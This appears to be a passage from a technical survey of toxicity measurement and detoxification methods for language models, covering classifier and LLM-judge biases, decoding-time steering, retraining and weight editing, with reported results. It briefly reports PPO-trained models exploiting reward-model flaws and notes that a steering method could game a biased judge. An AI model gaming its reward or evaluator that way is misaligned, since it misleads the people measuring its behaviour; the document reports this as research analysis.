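| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Criticism of the API itself | 18 |

They argue that researchers relied on the API because it was free, fast and already part of the main benchmarks, although nobody had shown it to be valid for all these uses. They especially criticise using it both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. If the API wrongly flags AAE as toxic, the filter removes it from the training data, and the model then scores better for not writing it.

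Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool when the service closes on December 31, 2026. It says there is now less demand for a separate product of this kind. After that date, researchers won't be able to use the API to score new text or check old results. To compare a new steering method with rectification, they will have to score text from both with a different tool.

Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Researchers can use this archive to check how closely a replacement matches the API, but a replacement that matched it would also reproduce its errors. Hartmann's group has also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions given to annotators.

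### Open classifiers and language-model judges

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. It runs on the user's own computer, so researchers can keep using the same version. But according to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers seven languages, compared with the API's eighteen.

OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that classify text according to a written policy. Users can adapt the policy to their own idea of harm, but results are comparable only if everyone uses the same policy. In a position paper, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that none of these tools combines stable versions with a clearly defined concept of toxicity, but they did not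 test how accurate the tools are.

A general-purpose language model can also rate the text. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) cites RTP-LX, a set of prompts labelled by people, on which GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of English texts closely matched human ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 240 combinations of models, instructions and rating scales on judging sentiment and toxicity, and in 67% of them the ratings differed significantly from people's. For toxicity, the language models still did much better than the older classifiers. Detoxify and the Perspective API both rated texts as substantially less toxic than people did, and Detoxify's error was about a quarter larger. More detailed instructions improved the language models' agreement with people.

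This underrating is compatible with the false alarms Welbl and colleagues reported, because a classifier can score toxic text too low on average and still score harmless text too high when it contains the word "gay".

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) found that all seven language models tested as toxicity judges were too likely to label a comment toxic if it contained the word "you". Deeper replies in online discussions address other people more often, so under the labels from Anthropic's Haiku, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while under human labels it declined slightly. A steering method might therefore get lower toxicity scores from such a judge merely by turning direct address into third-person narration.

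Yue also proves that such false trends can appear even when the model's ratings agree well with people's overall, because where the disagreements occur also matters. The proposed remedy, Threadsafe, has people label a selection of the comments and uses their labels to correct the model's ratings of the rest.

A simple version would also work for steered text. Suppose a language model flags 8% of 10,000 continuations as toxic. People then label a random 500 of them and find 3% toxic, while the model had flagged 7.6% of the same 500. Subtracting the 4.6-point difference from 8% gives a corrected rate of 3.4%. With 500 labels, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so distinguishing two steering methods with similar results would take many more labels.

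## Steering a frozen model or retraining it

A developer with access to a language model's weights can retrain it to produce less toxic text, using a method such as PPO or DPO, instead of steering it during decoding. The retrained model runs at its normal speed and needs neither a second network nor access to token probabilities. Any copy of its weights also keeps the effect of the training, whereas a copy of a steered model's weights is just the base model.

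A developer can adjust the strength of steering for each request, or switch it off for someone who studies abusive language. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) suspect that training a policy and a value function together is why PPO often does worse than best-of-K. Each change to the policy makes the value function's predictions out of date, and errors in the predictions mislead the policy. A frozen model instead gives the value function a fixed target.

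Whether steering or retraining takes less computation depends partly on how much text the model generates. Suppose steering doubles the computation per token, and retraining takes as much computation as generating a billion tokens without steering. If we ignore the computation needed to train the scorer, retraining takes less in total once the model has generated more than a billion tokens. But a developer who replaces the base model has to retrain again, while a scorer might still work with the new model.

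### Reusing a scorer

Mudgal and colleagues tested a scorer trained for PaLM 2-XXS on two other models without retraining it. They used it to lengthen the replies of PaLM 2-S and to make those of PaLM 2-XS more helpful and harmless. In both tests, it did about as well as best-of-K, the strongest competing method.

A scorer predicts how its original base model would finish a text, so it becomes less accurate the more the new model's writing differs from the old one's. Mudgal and colleagues describe the new base models as completely different, but all three belong to the PaLM 2 family. The result supports reusing a scorer when a developer upgrades a model within a family, but it is weaker evidence that a scorer would work on another company's model.

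The researchers also applied the scorer to a version of PaLM 2-XXS that they had trained with DPO. DPO had moved this model about 2.5 nats from the original, and blockwise control with $K = 8$ added about 2.5 more. At this total of 5 nats, the combination matched blockwise control alone with $K = 32$ on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a quarter as many candidates. At higher divergences, the combination was slightly better. It makes sense that it needs fewer candidates, because DPO has already made good replies more common.

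Adding the two divergences is only an approximation. The exact total is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{DPO}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The last term equals DPO's own 2.5 nats only if the replies are ordinary samples from the DPO model. Selection favours high-scoring replies, which DPO has probably already made more likely, so the true value is likely to be above 2.5 nats. But the figure for blockwise control is an upper bound, so the two errors may partly cancel.

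A DPO model that writes one reply uses much less computation than a system that samples $K$ candidates. To make the comparison fairer, Mudgal and colleagues let the DPO model write $K$ replies and return the best, with $K$ at 4, 8 or 16. When the reward was length, blockwise control on the frozen model had a better trade-off at every $K$, and its lead grew with $K$. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they compared only blockwise control and best-of-$K$, both selecting from the DPO model's text at $K = 4$, and the two performed equally well.

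They take the length result to suggest that blockwise control is strictly better than DPO even on an equal budget. This claim is too strong, because the result covers only length. Their budget also counts only the candidates, not the time spent scoring them.

### Value Augmented Sampling against PPO and DPO

Han and colleagues developed Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) independently of controlled decoding, but it uses the same rule. They present the rule as the exact solution under a limit on KL divergence, but the decision tree in *Q♯* is a counterexample for whole responses. They train their value network on targets that blend the final reward with the network's own predictions at later tokens, which puts these targets between those of CD-FUDGE and CD-Q.

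VAS evaluates only the $k$ most probable tokens and gives every other token the average of their values:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,a)} & \text{if } a \text{ is among the top } k \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda \bar V(s)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the average $\bar V(s)$, the unlikely tokens would in effect have a value of zero. If the top tokens all had values near −1 and λ were 5, the probability of each unlikely token relative to theirs would be multiplied by about 148. When the researchers removed this correction, their summaries got considerably worse.

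They used value networks with 7 billion parameters to steer Llama models of the same size. One test rewarded summaries for being faithful to the source, covering its main ideas or being concise. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the VAS summary, averaged over these three goals:

| Compared with | VAS preferred |
|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0% |
| PPO | 60.1% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% |
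| Best-of-128 | 49.1% |

On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred VAS to DPO 55% of the time and rated it about equal to best-of-128.

Matching best-of-128 is impressive, but the comparisons with retraining are less conclusive. Han and colleagues could not get PPO to train stably on the dialogue data, despite trying three software packages and more than 20 combinations of settings. This supports their complaint about PPO but doesn't show how well a successful run would perform. DPO trained directly on people's preferences, without the reward model that guided VAS. Both methods trained only low-rank adapters, a small set of added weights, so the tests don't cover full retraining.

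PPO's one apparent success was earning a higher reward than VAS for concise summaries, but GPT-4 rated those summaries lower, which suggests that PPO had exploited flaws in the reward model. When trained on all three rewards together, PPO alternated between them and ended up neglecting one. VAS improved all three by adding their separate values.

The strongest evidence for keeping the weights frozen comes from a test of unrelated knowledge. Han and colleagues chose versions of VAS and DPO with equal win rates in dialogue and gave them multiple-choice medical questions. The base model answered 33.8% correctly, VAS 31.1% and DPO 25.9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so DPO lost most of the base model's small advantage over chance. VAS also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation (4.29, compared with 3.91 for DPO and 3.38 for the base model), but none of these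 tests measured toxicity.

### Can a small model guide a large one?

Steering would take a lot of compute if the value network always had to be as large as the base model. Zhou and colleagues argue that a smaller one can be enough because judging text is often easier than writing it. Han and colleagues found some support for this when they guided a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 1-billion-parameter value network. GPT-4 rated the guided replies above the base model's 68% of the time, although larger value networks did better.

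Zhou and colleagues went much further and used Q♯ to steer models of 70 billion parameters on the 500 MATH problems. The last accuracy column counts the most common answer among eight attempts:

| Base model | Guide | One attempt | Majority of eight | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | None | 45.6% | 55.6% | – |
| | 1 billion | 46.4% | 55.5% | 3.12 |
| | 3 billion | 46.7% | 55.3% | 5.15 |
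| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 60.6% | 69.0% | – |
| | 1 billion | 63.1% | 72.5% | 4.98 |
| | 3 billion | 64.1% | 72.7% | 4.99 |

The smaller guide helped Llama 3.1 modestly. Its gain on Llama 3 was 0.8 percentage points, or four problems, and the majority vote didn't improve. Still, the guide added only slightly more to the 8-billion-parameter versions on the same problems (1.7 and 2.8 points), so it was almost as useful on models nearly nine times as large.

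Zhou and colleagues also suggest using a smaller guided model in place of the largest ones. With a majority vote over eight attempts, the guided 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 60.1%, almost the same as one attempt by the unguided 70-billion-parameter model. This saves memory but probably not computation. The smaller model and its guide have 9 billion parameters together, so eight attempts take about as much computation as one attempt with a 72-billion-parameter model, even if the guide runs only once per token.

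These tests used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. For toxicity, the most direct evidence that a small guide can work is that rectification succeeded on GPT-3.

Results can also vary widely with the choice of guide. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested guides that suggest tokens instead of predicting rewards. Each guide is a small model trained to follow instructions. Whenever the base model gives its most probable token less than 0.4, the guide's first choice replaces it, a method known as Nudging. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K:

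| Guide | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 67% |
| No guide, base model retrained | 87% | 86% |

The largest guide helped least, and retraining worked far better than any of the guides. On TruthfulQA, some guidance lowered accuracy. One of the two base models answered 58% of the questions correctly by itself, but none of the guided combinations exceeded 51%.

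Pairs tended to do worse when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues think that both models often do badly at the same points, so a bad suggestion leads the text somewhere the base model is even less certain, which brings in more suggestions. But frequent intervention seems to be more a symptom than the cause. Capping suggestions at 15% of tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2 to 9 percentage points in all four pairs tested. The share of the guide's suggestions that were among the base model's 50 most probable tokens did not predict which pairs would work.

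Their own method, BlendIn, mixes the two distributions instead of switching between them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \alpha\, P_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

The weight α depends mainly on the probability each model gives its top token. If that probability is 0.6 for the guide and 0.3 for the base model, α is about two-thirds. The system then picks the most probable token in the mixture.

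Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% over Nudging, but that figure reflects a rise from 10% to 15% on 100 safety prompts. On the full safety test, the same pair scored 90% with either method. No gain on any full test exceeded two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Gan and colleagues also do not explain why Nudging scored 10% on the sample but 90% on the full test, so the safety scores are hard to trust.

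A value network avoids part of the problem because it only ranks the base model's own candidates, but it can still rank them badly. Gan and colleagues recommend trying a pair on about 100 examples first, which takes around five minutes per setting. The same test would be sensible for value-guided steering.

### Access and running time

Some value networks process the prefix once and output a value for every token in the vocabulary. This is fast, but the network must share the base model's vocabulary. Others process the prefix with one candidate token added and return a single value. They must evaluate each candidate separately, but they can in principle use a different vocabulary, because software can convert the base model's tokens back into text and split that text into new tokens.

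Han and colleagues found the faster design harder to train. Some tokens appear so rarely in the training data that their values can be almost arbitrary. Considering only the most probable tokens and changing the network's structure each helped a great deal, but the slower design remained better. Zhou and colleagues also preferred the slower design, although its advantage was only 0.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

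If the base model needs $m$ units of computation per token and the value network needs $n$, evaluating $k$ candidates multiplies the total by

$$1 + \frac{kn}{m}$$

With computation proportional to the number of parameters and $k$ at 20, this gives:

| Base model | Value network | Computation compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 21 times |
| 7 billion | 1 billion | 3.9 times |
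| 70 billion | 1 billion | 1.3 times |

A small guide therefore keeps the computation added by steering manageable mainly when the base model is very large. Even without counting the reward model's scoring, best-of-128 takes 128 times the computation, about six times as much as the method in the first row. Han and colleagues measured a smaller gap in running time, finding VAS about 4.4 times faster than best-of-128 on a single graphics processor. Raising $k$ may not be worthwhile, since 10 or 20 candidates gave better summaries than 100 or 200 at the same λ.

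Steering through an API is also limited by which token probabilities the API returns. In 2024, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using the five token probabilities that OpenAI's API returned at each step. The task was to turn a request for a home into a series of search commands. They trained a value network with 1 billion parameters on 8,000 queries and whether GPT-3.5's responses succeeded. Steering raised the success rate from 17.4% to 27.9%, or from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included a worked example.

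Five candidates may be enough to choose the right command, but after a hostile prompt all five could lead to toxic text. The rectification tests on GPT-3 used 100 candidates. Tokenwise steering also needs a new request for every token, because the provider needs the chosen token to calculate the next probabilities. A 200-token reply to a 100-token prompt therefore takes 200 requests containing about 40,000 tokens in total. Best-of-K needs only one request per candidate reply, so it is usually more practical for a model behind an API.

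### Editing the weights directly

A developer who has the weights can also edit them without a full training run. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, propose a method called GLOSS, which changes the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers adds a list of numbers, or vector, to the model's internal representation of the text. GLOSS removes the directions in this internal space that are most closely linked to toxic words:

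1. The model processes 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, and the software finds the main directions in which each layer's outputs differ.
2. It converts each direction into the tokens that the direction makes more probable, and counts how many are on a list of offensive words.
3. It combines the highest-scoring directions from all layers into a smaller set of perpendicular directions, $v_1$ to $v_r$.
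4. It removes these directions from each layer's output weights $W$:

$$W_{\text{clean}} = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i v_i^\top\right) W$$

The feed-forward layers then can't add anything along these directions. Removing individual vectors is less effective, because the remaining ones can combine to produce the same result. When Duan and colleagues switched off the 500 most toxic vectors in a small Qwen3 model, its toxicity score fell by only 0.04.

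The table compares GLOSS with several other methods on the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Each cell gives the Detoxify toxicity score for the first ten tokens, then the perplexity. Self-Examination uses a language model to check the response for harm, and ProFS removes separate directions from each layer.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
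| No change | 0.452 / 10.60 | 0.469 / 9.67 | 0.427 / 9.71 | 0.424 / 15.76 |
| Training on safe replies | 0.415 / 10.73 | 0.416 / 9.53 | 0.368 / 10.88 | 0.387 / 15.86 |
| DPO | 0.392 / 11.28 | 0.292 / 9.92 | 0.275 / 10.71 | 0.291 / 15.16 |
| ProFS | 0.317 / 12.47 | 0.227 / 10.75 | 0.296 / 11.59 | 0.231 / 18.76 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.339 / 14.95 | 0.343 / 11.35 | 0.322 / 13.52 | 0.354 / 17.18 |
| Self-Examination | 0.243 / 10.62 | 0.242 / 9.66 | 0.248 / 9.71 | 0.276 / 15.87 |
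| GLOSS | 0.253 / 11.38 | 0.214 / 10.14 | 0.245 / 11.16 | 0.228 / 17.37 |

GLOSS produced less toxic text than DPO on all four models, but with somewhat higher perplexity. Removing random directions from Qwen3-8B left its toxicity at 0.462 and raised its perplexity to 13.83, so the choice of directions matters. But DPO and the training on safe replies used only 2,000 pairs, compared with about 161,000 examples in the helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the comparison is a poor test of large-scale retraining.

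Self-Examination is the most interesting competitor to GLOSS because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It beat GLOSS on Qwen3-8B, nearly matched it on Llama and barely changed perplexity on any model. But its extra check adds time to every response, while GLOSS adds none after the edit.

Duan and colleagues did not test rectification, controlled decoding or RAD, but GLOSS and RAD can be roughly compared on Llama 3.1-8B. GLOSS reduced the toxicity score by 43% and raised perplexity by 15%. In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests, RAD with λ at 50 reduced toxicity by 58% and raised perplexity by 26%. The effects are similar in size, but the studies used different toxicity classifiers and text lengths, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better.

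GLOSS's scores may also overstate how much it reduces toxicity. The method selects directions with a list of offensive words, and Detoxify tends to rate any profanity as toxic, so part of the improvement could come from less swearing rather than less abuse. Duan and colleagues note that another measure of toxicity could replace the word list. The edit also applies to every request, so a developer who wants an unrestricted version for novelists or content moderators has to keep a second copy of the model.
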